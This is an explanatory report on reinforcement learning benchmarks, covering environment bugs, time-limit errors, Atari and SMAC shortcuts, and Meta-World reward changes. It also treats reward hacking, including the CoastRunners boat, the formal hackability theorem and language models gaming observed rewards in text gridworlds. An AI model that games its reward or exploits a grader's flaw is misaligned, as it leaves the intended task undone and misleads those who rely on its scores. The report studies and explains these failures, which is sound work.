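# Errors and reward hacking in reinforcement learning benchmarks, and how to choose tasks that test a claim

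## What is a reinforcement learning environment, and what is a benchmark for?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agent acts inside another program called the environment. After each action, the environment returns an observation, which describes what the agent can now see, and a reward, which is a number. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. Researchers have used this method to train agents to play Go and Atari video games and to control simulated robots. AI companies now use it to train language models to write code and operate office software.

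Researchers judge new methods, and increasingly finished models, by how much reward they collect in shared environments. The people who write these environments make mistakes in the code, choose rewards that do not match the intended task, and leave easy ways to get a high score. A high score therefore may not show that a method or model can do that task well.

### The parts of an environment

One simple environment is a grid of five by five cells. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner, and the goal is in the top-right corner. At each step the agent moves up, down, left or right, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it was. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. Researchers call this kind of toy world a gridworld, and they like it because they can work out the right answers by hand.

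The mathematical model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. As Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, sets it out, an MDP has five parts. In the gridworld they are:

- the states, which are the 25 cells
- the actions, which are the four moves
- the starting distribution, which here puts all its probability on the bottom-left cell
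- the reward function, which gives 1 for a move into the goal and 0 otherwise
- the transition probabilities, which give the chance that an action taken in one state leads to another

Every transition probability on this grid is 0 or 1, but some would fall in between if the floor were slippery and one move in ten went sideways. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, regardless of how the agent got there.

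A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. "Go up until you meet the wall, then go right" is a policy. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards counted for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Since the gridworld gives its reward only on the last of T moves, the return is γ to the power T − 1. The shortest route takes 8 moves, so its return with γ = 0.99 is 0.99⁷, or about 0.93. An agent that takes 200 moves to reach the goal gets about 0.14. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) uses a maze with the same reward and discount, where the trained agent settled on routes of 15 to 17 steps, with returns around 0.85. The value of a policy is its expected return, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

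With γ = 1, the 8-move route and the 200-move route both earn 1, so the agent gains nothing by taking the shorter one. The best policy therefore depends on γ. Castro points out that most agents learn to maximise a discounted sum of rewards, but researchers report Atari scores as undiscounted sums.

In code, an environment is mostly two functions. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the library of that name, which succeeded OpenAI's Gym. In this library, the reset function draws a starting state and returns the first observation. The step function takes an action, draws the next state, and returns a new observation, a reward, and two flags that show whether and how the episode has ended. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this pattern as the standard interface for single-agent environments.

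There are two flags because an episode can end in two ways. Termination means that the task is over because the agent has entered the goal. Truncation means that a time limit, say 100 moves, ran out before the agent got there. Towers and colleagues explain why a learning algorithm has to treat these differently. Many algorithms estimate the value of a state, meaning the discounted reward still to come from it. This value is 0 after termination, since no more reward can come. If the episode was truncated, the agent might have earned more, so the algorithm should use its own estimate of the last state's value. Suppose that time runs out with the agent one cell short of the goal, where a competent agent would have collected a reward of 1 on the next move. An algorithm that mistakes the truncation for a termination gives that cell a value of 0, even though it is one of the best in the grid.

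The distinction also changes what counts as good behaviour. Towers and colleagues give the example of a car that has to complete a fixed number of laps. If the last lap terminates the episode, the best policy may cross the line at a speed and angle that would cause a crash a moment later, because the episode ends before the crash. If the episode is truncated instead, the agent has reason to drive as though the race continued, which means giving up a little reward.

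So far the agent has seen its own coordinates, which completely determine the state, so the problem is fully observed. Now suppose that a coin toss puts the goal in either the top-left or the bottom-right corner, that a sign in the starting cell shows which, and that a wall leaves only one way out of that cell. If the agent sees only its coordinates and the contents of its current cell, the two cases look identical after the first move. A policy that depends only on the current observation will then head for the wrong corner half the time, while an agent that remembers the sign will not. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, models such problems by adding a set of observations and a rule linking them to the hidden states.

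Partial observation is common. A single frame of the Atari game Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so most agents receive the last four frames together. Castro argues that Atari games are better described as POMDPs for reasons like this, and shows that changing the number of frames strongly affects the scores of DQN, a standard Atari-playing agent.

### A coding task has the same structure

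The formalism used for a dot on a grid also applies to language-model agents. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) trained a model to fix bugs in real software projects and described the task as a POMDP in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*.

| Part | Gridworld | Bug-fixing task |
|---|---|---|
| State | The agent's cell | Files, source code and running processes, mostly hidden from the agent |
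| Action | A move | A command, such as a file search or an edit |
| Observation | The agent's coordinates | The command's output; at the start, a written description of the bug |
| Reward | 1 on entering the goal | 1 if the final patch passes the tests, otherwise 0 |
| Termination | The agent enters the goal | The agent issues a "submit" command |
| Truncation | Limit on moves | Limit on turns |

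A mathematics question that the model answers in one go is the degenerate case, with a single action and no feedback along the way.

The same interface can serve very different tasks. Rodionov (2026) ran one unchanged agent on visual puzzle games, mazes and command-line jobs in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* by having every environment accept actions and return observations in a common format. The environment ends the session, which does not imply that the agent succeeded. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) is a set of long command-line tasks, each consisting of an instruction, a sealed-off computer system, configuration settings and a program that checks the result. The agent works until it succeeds or runs out of time.

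The checking program is an example of a verifier, which is the set of tests, program or model that decides whether an agent's output counts as a success. The gridworld's verifier is one line of code that compares two positions. A bug fix can't be checked this way because many different patches can be correct, so somebody has to write a procedure that distinguishes correct patches from incorrect ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) sorts verifiers by what they do. Some compare a final answer with a reference answer, some run the agent's code or check its proof, and some use another language model as a judge. The reward a verifier gives can differ from the reward the designer intended. A false positive rewards an incorrect output, such as a broken patch that passes a thin set of tests. A false negative rejects a correct output, such as "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2"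 and the verifier compares strings of characters.

Designers choose what the reward is intended to measure. Gupta and Joshi note that a designer who cares about valid reasoning should count a correct answer reached through faulty steps as a false positive. During training, Golubev and colleagues reduced the reward for episodes that ran past a set number of turns, so it depended on the episode's length as well as on whether the patch worked.

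The meaning of "environment" varies. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people at companies that build and buy environments for the research group Epoch AI, use the word for the available actions and their surroundings, and call the prompt and its grader the "task". This report follows the older usage, in which the environment includes the reward. Barber and Denain also report that AI companies use the same environments for training and testing. Training is by far the larger use, according to one employee of a company that builds them. A faulty grader can therefore distort a published score and also shape the next model's behaviour.

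### What people use benchmarks to claim

A benchmark is an environment or set of environments with a fixed procedure and score, which researchers use to compare methods or models. The gridworld becomes a benchmark once people agree, for example, to train for 10,000 steps and score each method by its average return over the last 100 episodes.

*Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) contrasts a benchmark with a simulator that an engineer builds to develop a controller for one robot. That simulator has served its purpose if the controller works. Hardly anyone needs a program that plays Atari games. Researchers use the games as a stand-in for a wider class of problems that are harder to specify, and they hope that success on the games goes with success on those problems.

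People offer benchmark results in support of three kinds of claim, and these need different evidence.

A ranking claim holds that method A scores higher than method B. This is the usual kind of claim. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, surveyed reinforcement learning papers from the 2022 NeurIPS conference and found that 91% of those with experiments evaluated performance. Even a ranking claim is about algorithms rather than single runs, and it needs many runs because two runs of the same algorithm can differ. Patterson and colleagues compare an algorithm to a subspecies of rat and a trained agent to one rat in a maze.

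An explanation claim gives a reason why a method works. Suppose that method A gives the agent a small bonus for visiting new cells, and that A reaches the goal sooner than method B. The bonus may be the cause, or A's settings may be better tuned, and the score would be the same either way. Jordan and colleagues' main complaint about benchmarking is that it can show that an algorithm worked but not why. They recommend controlled experiments on how a method works, which they call scientific testing, a term from the researcher J. N. Hooker. On the gridworld, such an experiment could remove the bonus and change nothing else. About 35% of the papers in their survey contained experiments of this kind.

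An ability claim holds that an agent can do something in general, such as plan a route. The score is then evidence about a capacity that nobody observes directly, and it is good evidence only if the test has construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes as measuring the phenomenon it intends to measure. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) breaks the inference into steps. One goes from the observed score to the expected score on new cases of the same kind, another to scores on related benchmarks, and a further one to the task in the abstract. Each step adds conditions. The step to the abstract task requires that the test problem describes that task, that the test cases cover it, and that the metric reflects doing it well. The paper deals with fixed data sets, such as collections of labelled photographs. Its statistical conditions do not transfer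 neatly to agents that generate their own data by acting, but its conditions on how the problem, cases and metric represent the task do.

### Coding errors, misspecification, shortcuts and reward hacking

Four different things can stand between a score and a claim, and writers often run them together.

A coding error makes a program do something its programmer did not mean to write. In Python, position −1 in a list is the last item, so if the programmer forgets to check for the gridworld's outer wall, an agent can reach the goal in two moves by going left and then down from the starting corner.

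Misspecification is a mismatch between the task an environment encodes and the task its designers intended, and it can occur in the reward even when the code runs exactly as written. Suppose that the designer, hoping to speed up learning, adds 0.1 for every move that brings the agent closer to the goal but forgets to subtract 0.1 for every move away. The direct route now earns 1.8 before discounting, while stepping back and forth between two cells until a 100-move limit earns 5. The reward the environment gives is called the proxy reward, to distinguish it from the true reward, which measures what the designers wanted. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, makes this distinction by giving each environment a reward that the agent observes and a performance score hidden from the agent.

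A shortcut is a way to score well without the ability the designers want the task to require, and it can exist even when the reward is correct. Suppose the gridworld is meant to test whether an agent can read a map, but the goal is always in the same corner. An agent can then earn full marks by moving four squares up and four to the right, without reading the map. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found a shortcut in τ-bench, whose airline tasks put the agent in the role of a customer-service worker. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes, and the correct outcome is that nothing happens. An agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the tasks and beat an agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024. Zhu and colleagues class this as a failure of task validity,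 because agents could succeed without the target ability. They use "outcome validity" for whether a passing grade means that the agent did the task. A bad patch that passes its tests would violate outcome validity.

Reward hacking occurs when an agent gets a high proxy reward in a way that fails the intended task, as the gridworld agent does by stepping back and forth for its 5 points. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines it formally in terms of policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy as hacking when its true reward falls below that of a reference policy.

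Real cases do not always fit the definition. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the safety gridworlds to text and gave them to language models. In one, where the agent should drive laps around a small track, GPT-5-mini got stuck in a loop between two cells. Çağatan and Zhao call this reward hacking, but it looks at least partly like incompetence, because the model failed the task and its observed reward averaged only 9.43, against 24.07 for a Qwen model that completed its laps. Their tomato-watering environment gives a clearer example, in which GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the observed reward and 3.41 on the hidden one.

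An environment can contain a flaw for years without any reward hacking if no agent finds it. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) warn in *Specification gaming* that a better learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. A flaw can also fall under several of these headings. For example, the missing wall check is a coding error that also creates a shortcut for any agent that finds it.

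How much a flaw matters depends on the claim. Krakovna and colleagues argue that when Atari games are used to test learning algorithms, it does not matter whether the agent wins through a loophole, because the algorithm is meant to maximise the reward it receives. The loophole does matter to anyone who wants the task itself done, because the agent can earn the reward without doing it. If method A finds the hole in the gridworld's wall and method B does not, A earns a higher return in that program, but this does not show whether A is better at finding its way across a grid.

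## How do errors get into an environment?

A missing wall check is easy to find in a gridworld that fits on one screen of code. Most environments are larger and consist of several programs by different people. To train an agent on an Atari game, a researcher runs the original game inside Stella, an emulator of the console. The Arcade Learning Environment sends joystick commands to the emulator and reads back the screen and the score. The researcher's code usually calls the Arcade Learning Environment through a library such as Gymnasium. Each of these programs has settings that change the MDP, so two researchers who both report a score on Breakout may have trained their agents on different problems.

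### States, actions and rewards in Atari

Castro finds that nearly every part of an obvious way to describe an Atari game as an MDP doesn't match what the code does. In that description, the screen is the state, the joystick position is the action and the emulator is the transition function.

By default, the libraries repeat each of the agent's actions for four frames (frame skipping), so the four images that the agent receives together (frame stacking) do not come from consecutive frames. Each image merges two neighbouring frames because the console could draw an object on every other frame and rely on the slow fade of a 1970s television to hide the flicker, as *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) explains. An agent that saw only every fourth frame might never see such an object. Together, the four images summarise about fifteen frames. Changing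 either the frame skip or the number of stacked frames strongly affects DQN's scores. Castro's results come from five games with five runs per setting, a number of runs that Patterson and colleagues consider too small for strong claims in almost all cases.

The console's joystick and fire button allow 18 combinations. Most libraries by default remove those that do nothing new in a given game, which leaves 8 in the shooting game Phoenix. People played Pong and Breakout with a smoothly turning paddle instead of a joystick, but the Arcade Learning Environment reduces the paddle to three positions. Castro found that DQN's scores also depend heavily on whether it gets the full or reduced set of actions.

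Rewards differ between games by orders of magnitude, which makes it hard to use the same learning settings for all of them. The team that introduced DQN in 2015 therefore clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, and others followed. Clipping turns a reward of 1,000 into a reward of 1, so an agent that can collect either two rewards of 1 or one reward of 1,000 will learn to prefer the two small ones, although researchers judge it by the unclipped score. The clipped reward is a proxy that the researchers themselves have substituted for the game's score.

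Castro objects that researchers do not state these settings precisely. None of the settings is a coding error, but leaving one unclear can spoil a comparison, as the rule for ending an episode shows. Many games give the player several lives. Some researchers end a training episode when the player loses one life, and others when the game is over. In 2017, Machado and colleagues recommended waiting until the game is over, partly because earlier work had found that ending on a lost life can lower an agent's performance. Eight years later, Castro reported that ending on a lost life is off by default in Dopamine and Gymnasium but on by default in CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3, and that switching it can change DQN's scores a lot. A researcher who runs a new method in one library and copies the DQN score from another may mistake the effect of this setting for an effect of the method.

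### The time-limit error

If an episode ends when the player loses a life, the learning algorithm treats future reward as zero, which is wrong whenever the player has lives left. Time limits cause the same mistake in a much wider range of tasks.

Many algorithms learn the value of a state by moving their estimate towards a target after every step. The target is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state:

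target = r + γ × (estimated value of the next state)

Using one estimate to improve another like this is called bootstrapping. After a termination, the target is just r.

Suppose a task gives a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, with γ = 1. A state 400 steps from the goal is worth −400, so the correct target for a step from there toward the goal is −1 + (−399) = −400. If the time limit runs out on that step and the algorithm treats the cutoff as a termination, the target becomes −1, which is the correct value for a state one step from the goal. Patterson and colleagues list this among the common errors in reinforcement learning experiments, since it raises the value of states that may be far from the goal.

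Even when only a few targets are wrong, bootstrapping spreads their error to other states. Suppose that cutoffs hit one step in 200, regardless of the agent's state. The estimate for a state n steps from the goal then settles at −(1 − 0.995ⁿ)/0.005, which is about −173 for n = 400 and −127 for n = 200. These estimates differ by about 46, although the true difference is 200. The cutoffs have the same effect as an unintended discount factor of 0.995.

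In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) worked out that the right way to handle a time limit depends on whether the limit is part of the task. If it is, the agent needs to know how much time is left, because otherwise two situations that call for different actions look the same. If the limit is only there to give the agent varied experience in training, the algorithm should bootstrap at the cutoff as it does at any other step.

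They illustrated this in a gridworld with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite one, where each move gave a reward of −1 and an episode lasted at most three steps. A standard agent always headed for the nearest goal, even when it had too little time to get there, which is not optimal with or without the time limit. An agent that observed the time remaining headed for the nearest goal if it could reach it and otherwise stayed put, which is optimal with the limit. An agent that bootstrapped at cutoffs always headed for the reward of 50, which is optimal without the limit.

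The effect also appears in simulated robots. Pardo and colleagues trained PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, on Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to move forward. With bootstrapping at cutoffs, an agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. When they instead made the time limit part of the task and told the agent how much time was left, it learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also found significant improvements from bootstrapping at time limits, especially on the simulated robots Ant and HalfCheetah, and noted that researchers often don't document this choice.

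At least one published finding seems to depend partly on how the algorithm handled a time limit. Many algorithms store past experience in a replay buffer and learn from random samples of it. Zhang and Sutton reported in 2017 that a badly sized buffer can seriously harm learning. Pardo and colleagues reproduced the effect in one of the gridworlds from that study, which had a limit of 200 steps. When they changed the algorithm to bootstrap at the cutoff, it learned much faster, and the size of the buffer hardly mattered. In that gridworld, at least, most of the harm came from the way the algorithm handled the time limit. Patterson and colleagues suspect that the software behind the paper that introduced Soft Actor-Critic, a popular robot-learning algorithm, had a similar fault, which may have put a rival method at a disadvantage.

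Besides the two flags that Towers and colleagues describe, an algorithm needs the last state before the cutoff. Simulators that run many copies of a task at once often reset a copy as soon as its episode ends and return the first observation of the next episode. An algorithm that bootstraps from this observation values the last action before the cutoff as if it had led to the start of a new episode. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), which trains legged robots with Soft Actor-Critic, had to modify its simulation software to get the observation from before the reset.

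Gymnasium has changed how it handles this. According to *Gymnasium Release Notes*, by the Farama Foundation, which maintains the library, older versions stored the final observation in a dictionary of extra information. Some algorithms needed an additional calculation to use it, and programmers often left that out because they assumed that episodes only ever terminate. Version 1.0, released in October 2024, delays the reset by one step, so users have to discard the false transition that links the end of one episode to the start of the next. Version 1.1 brought the old behaviour back as an option because some users depended on it.

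An environment can also report truncation when it should report termination. CarRacing used to do this when the car completed the track, so an algorithm that handles truncation correctly would have added the value of further driving that could never take place. Gymnasium 1.0 changed the signal to termination and gave the environment a new version number.

### Games that an agent can play blind

The Atari console had no source of random numbers. In almost all games, the emulator starts from the same state every time and responds to the same actions in the same way. An agent can therefore do well by memorising a sequence of button presses, without using the screen. This is a shortcut and not a bug, because the emulator is faithful to the original machine, but it means that a high score alone does not show that an agent can react to what it sees. A policy that ignores observations is called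 open-loop, and one that responds to them is called closed-loop.

Some developers of the Arcade Learning Environment wrote an algorithm called the Brute to show how far an agent can exploit determinism. It stores every sequence of actions it has tried, follows the best one so far and occasionally takes a random action to look for a better one. Because the game is deterministic, one attempt is enough to learn a sequence's exact score. In an early comparison, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

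Machado and colleagues proposed a remedy called sticky actions. At each frame, with a probability of 0.25, the environment ignores the agent's new action and repeats the previous one. A new action thus takes effect at once three times in four, one frame late about 19% of the time, and later still in the remaining 6%. An agent that watches the screen can correct for such small delays. A memorised sequence soon stops matching the game. Machado and colleagues trained each method for 50 million frames on five games, with these average scores:

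| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute won two of the five games when they were deterministic, but none once actions were sticky. DQN's score never fell by more than about 11%. A third method, which learned from hand-designed image features, scored 18% lower on Asterix and 19% lower on Space Invaders, so sticky actions may also make some games a little harder for agents that look at the screen.

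An older remedy made the agent do nothing for a random number of frames, up to 30, at the start of each episode. Machado and colleagues point out that this changes only the starting state, so everything afterwards is as predictable as before and methods like the Brute still do well. In Freeway the idle frames have no effect. They also considered replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones, but in a game such as Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, one wrong move can send the character over the edge. With sticky actions, the agent can usually cancel a move before it becomes dangerous.

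Sticky actions have since become the default in version 5 of the Atari environments. The *Changelog* of SLM Lab, another reinforcement learning library, notes that most published library benchmarks, including those of CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3, still use the version 4 default, without sticky actions. Their scores are not directly comparable with scores from version 5.

A similar weakness went unnoticed for years in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of 14 battle scenarios from the strategy game StarCraft II. Each learning agent controls one soldier and sees only part of the battlefield, so researchers used SMAC to test whether agents can cooperate with limited information. By 2022 the best methods won almost every battle. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) tested whether agents needed to see the battlefield at all, by training policies that chose actions using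 only the number of steps since the battle began and the agent's own identity number.

Overall, these blind policies did much worse than normal ones, but the gap varied greatly between scenarios. In several of the easier scenarios, a blind version of one leading algorithm did as well as the normal version. In others it did worse but still won often. Ellis and colleagues found only four scenarios in which neither of the two algorithms they tried could learn a good blind policy. In one of these, corridor, six units have to hold a narrow passage against twenty-four.

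They could also predict a trained agent's value estimates from the step number with every feature of the battlefield hidden, with an error of 5 to 10% for most of the episode. The armies always had the same units in the same places, so each battle unfolded in much the same way and the step number was a good guide to what was happening.

Their replacement, SMACv2, randomises each team's units and starting positions in every episode. Ellis and colleagues report that blind policies no longer learn successfully in it. In the original benchmark, the agents' fields of view were also so wide that they mostly saw the same things. An optional harder setting in SMACv2 addresses this by guaranteeing sight of an enemy only to the first agent to spot it, so the others have to rely on that agent's behaviour.

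The original SMAC results still show which algorithms win those 14 scenarios more often, but for many of the scenarios they are weak evidence about cooperation under partial information. Google Scholar listed more than 600 papers citing the benchmark when Ellis and colleagues wrote their paper.

### Slippery feet and floating blocks

In simulated robot tasks, the physics can also contain errors. One popular set of tasks uses the MuJoCo physics simulator, and its robots must walk, hop, stand up or push objects. The tasks first appeared in 2016, and hundreds if not thousands of papers have used them, according to Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*. This announcement of the fifth version, released with Gymnasium 1.0, lists errors that had remained in earlier versions.

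One robot's left foot had a friction coefficient of 1.9 and its right foot 0.9, so the left foot gripped the floor much better. In another error, robots received the "healthy" reward, a bonus for keeping the body in an acceptable position, even on steps when they were not healthy. Farama Foundation says that robots learn faster if they receive it only when healthy. In another case, the reward included a penalty for contact forces that was always zero.

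An earlier GitHub bug report, *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, described a related fault. Contact forces were zero in the Ant and Humanoid tasks with version 2.0 of the simulator, but correct with older versions. Two laboratories could therefore install a task with the same name and train on different rewards, depending on which version of the simulator they had.

In the Pusher task, a robot arm pushes a block to a target. The block's density in the model file was far too low, and the release notes describe the block as lighter than air. This caused trouble only when bug fixes in version 3 of the MuJoCo simulator exposed the mistake. Farama Foundation blocked the old task from running with the new simulator and corrected the block's density in the next version of the task.

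The release notes record similar faults in other tasks:

- In Lunar Lander, a reset did not fully delete the old world, so supposedly identical episodes could differ. The optional wind also failed to change from one episode to the next.
- In a version of the pole-balancing task CartPole that runs many copies at once, the step counter did not go back to zero on reset.
- In Taxi, an option for rainy weather arrived in June 2025 and did not behave as documented until a correction in April 2026.

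Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* for a companion library of robot tasks describe an error caused by running two steps in the wrong order. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot walks to a goal, and in one mode a new goal appears when it arrives. The code moved the goal before calculating the reward, so it compared the robot's position with the new goal, which the robot had had no chance to reach. A 2023 release swapped the two steps.

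Some of these errors matter more than others. Two methods tested on the robot with one slippery foot face the same error, so a large difference between their scores probably means something, although one method may cope better with that error. Errors in the reward are more serious for anyone who wants the robot to walk well, because they change which behaviour earns the most reward. Comparing a score from version 4 with one from version 5 mixes two tasks, though readers can at least see this from the version numbers.

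### A reward function that changed under the same name

Meta-World is a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or placing an object on a target. Researchers use it to test whether one agent can learn many tasks. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta-World's developers had replaced the reward functions without clearly marking the change, and that papers then compared results obtained with the old and new functions.

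The developers had good reasons to replace the original rewards, V1. They had written V1 for one task, in which the arm picks up an object and places it, and had adapted it to the others by deleting steps. For some tasks the reward was misspecified, because maximising it would never produce a policy with a high success rate. V1 also depended on whether the gripper had closed on the object earlier in the episode, which breaks the Markov assumption. The developers wrote the new rewards, V2, largely from scratch for each task and kept them all on a similar scale. In the pick-and-place task, the reward per step reaches about 1,200 under V1 and 10 under V2.

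People who followed Meta-World's code could see that its rewards had changed, but others missed it. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) explains in an appendix that its baseline results differ from those in the original Meta-World paper because the developers had rewritten the rewards after users reported problems.

McLean and colleagues examine a comparison that Hendawy and colleagues published in 2024 with their new method, MOORE. The MOORE result used V2 rewards, while the result for an older method, Soft Modularization, came from V1. McLean and colleagues ran both methods, and a third called PaCo, on both sets of rewards. These are the success rates, in per cent, on the ten-task version of the benchmark:

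| Method | As published in 2024 | Re-run with V1 | Re-run with V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| PaCo | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |

In the published figures, MOORE leads Soft Modularization by 17 percentage points. Soft Modularization is ahead by about 2 points when both use V2 rewards and by 10 when both use V1, so the published lead came from the change of rewards. The 85.4 given for PaCo in the later comparison also doesn't match PaCo's own paper, which reported 71.6, close to the re-run.

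The result for all 50 tasks is less clear. MOORE's published lead over Soft Modularization was 72.9 to 61.0. In the re-run with V2 rewards, the two methods are about level, with MOORE at 65.3 and Soft Modularization at 65.8. But McLean and colleagues report 72.0 for MOORE in a separate table of replications, also with V2 rewards, which would leave it about 6 points ahead.

The reward scale affects some algorithms more than others, so a change that might look like mere rescaling can change how they rank. All the multi-task methods that McLean and colleagues tested did better with V2, probably because they learn value estimates, which are easier to fit when rewards have similar sizes across tasks. Of the two methods they tested that are meant to adapt quickly to new tasks, MAML did about equally well with either set, but RL² did much worse with V1. This is most likely because RL² takes the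 raw reward as part of its input, and values in the hundreds disrupt its training.

One older result may now be impossible to check. The paper on PCGrad, a 2020 method, reported a 90% success rate on the ten tasks, but McLean and colleagues got 70.5% with V1 rewards. They think the original experiments probably used an early version of Meta-World that is no longer available.

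## What do agents do when the reward is wrong?

When Meta-World's developers changed its rewards, the rankings of methods changed, but the agents were still learning to move objects with a robot arm. Other faulty rewards lead an agent away from the task altogether.

### A boat that never finished the race

In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people think the aim is to finish the course quickly, ahead of the other boats. But players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the score doesn't directly reward progress around the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the company had assumed a high score would mean a finished race, and had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

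The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. Its boat kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way. The agent still scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than it could have by completing the course normally.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why circling can be the optimal policy. Suppose that finishing takes 50 steps, pays 100 and ends the episode. A lap of the lagoon takes 10 steps and pays 30, and the agent can go on circling for ever. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward that lies t steps ahead is worth 0.99ᵗ of its face value:

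finishing: 100 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 60.5

looping: 30 × (0.99¹⁰ + 0.99²⁰ + 0.99³⁰ + …) = 30 × 0.99¹⁰ / (1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 284

The agent could also do a few laps and then finish, but after every lap it faces the same choice between 60.5 and 284, so finishing is never the better option.

The sum in brackets is about 9.46, so looping is optimal unless the reward per lap falls below 60.5 / 9.46, or about 6.4. If the reward per lap stays at 30, the reward for finishing would have to rise from 100 to about 469 to make finishing optimal. With the original rewards, changing the discount factor does not help, because finishing is worth at most about 27% as much as looping at any discount factor. Even an agent that ignored everything beyond the first 50 steps would prefer to loop, since four laps earn 120 in 40 steps, more than the 100 for finishing.

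Krakovna and colleagues describe the targets as a shaping reward, meaning a reward for steps on the way to a goal. A shaping reward can change the optimal policy unless it is "potential-based". To make it so, the designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as the distance covered along the course, and gives a reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for a move from s to s′. The boat then gains reward by going forward and loses it by returning. If the final state has a potential of 0, the discounted shaping rewards over an episode add up to −Φ(starting state). That sum is the same for every policy, so the shaping rewards can't change which policy is best. The gridworld reward that gave 0.1 for moving closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away was not potential-based.

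### When is a proxy reward hackable?

CoastRunners had an obviously poor proxy. Skalse and colleagues asked whether a better one could be completely safe to optimise. In their notation, J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the values of a policy π under two reward functions. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

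Switching from one policy to the other raises the first reward and lowers the second. When the boat switches from finishing the race to circling, for example, its score rises but it does worse at what the designers wanted.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the owner values each room at 1, a proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because it never ranks one choice of rooms above another that the owner prefers. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. Small inaccuracies can also matter. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, a proxy that gives 1 per room is unhackable.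 If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although the owner values the pair at only 2.5.

The safe cases depend on the robot making deterministic choices. If it can act at random, the proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom becomes hackable with respect to the true reward. For example, one policy cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing, while another always cleans the kitchen. Their values are 0.5 and 0 under the proxy but 0.5 and 1 under the true reward, so the two rewards rank the policies in opposite orders.

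The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates it as saying that if a set of policies contains an open set, any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on it are equivalent. A reward is trivial if it gives every policy the same value, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the same order. The open-set condition means, roughly, that the set includes some policy together with every slight variation on it, as the set of all randomised policies does. If the true reward is non-trivial on such a set, an unhackable proxy either ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or is useless for choosing between them.

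A policy's value is linear in its visit counts, which measure how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The value is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of possible visit counts, and a policy's value rises as its counts move in that direction. If two reward functions define different directions, an agent that can vary its policy freely can make a small change that raises its value under one and lowers it under the other.

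The theorem doesn't apply to a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones in a finite MDP. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects the second theorem. Under the corrected version, a finite set always has a useful, unhackable and non-equivalent proxy, as long as the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line. This is only limited reassurance, because many learning algorithms gradually adjust the probabilities of actions and so aren't restricted to a finite set of policies.

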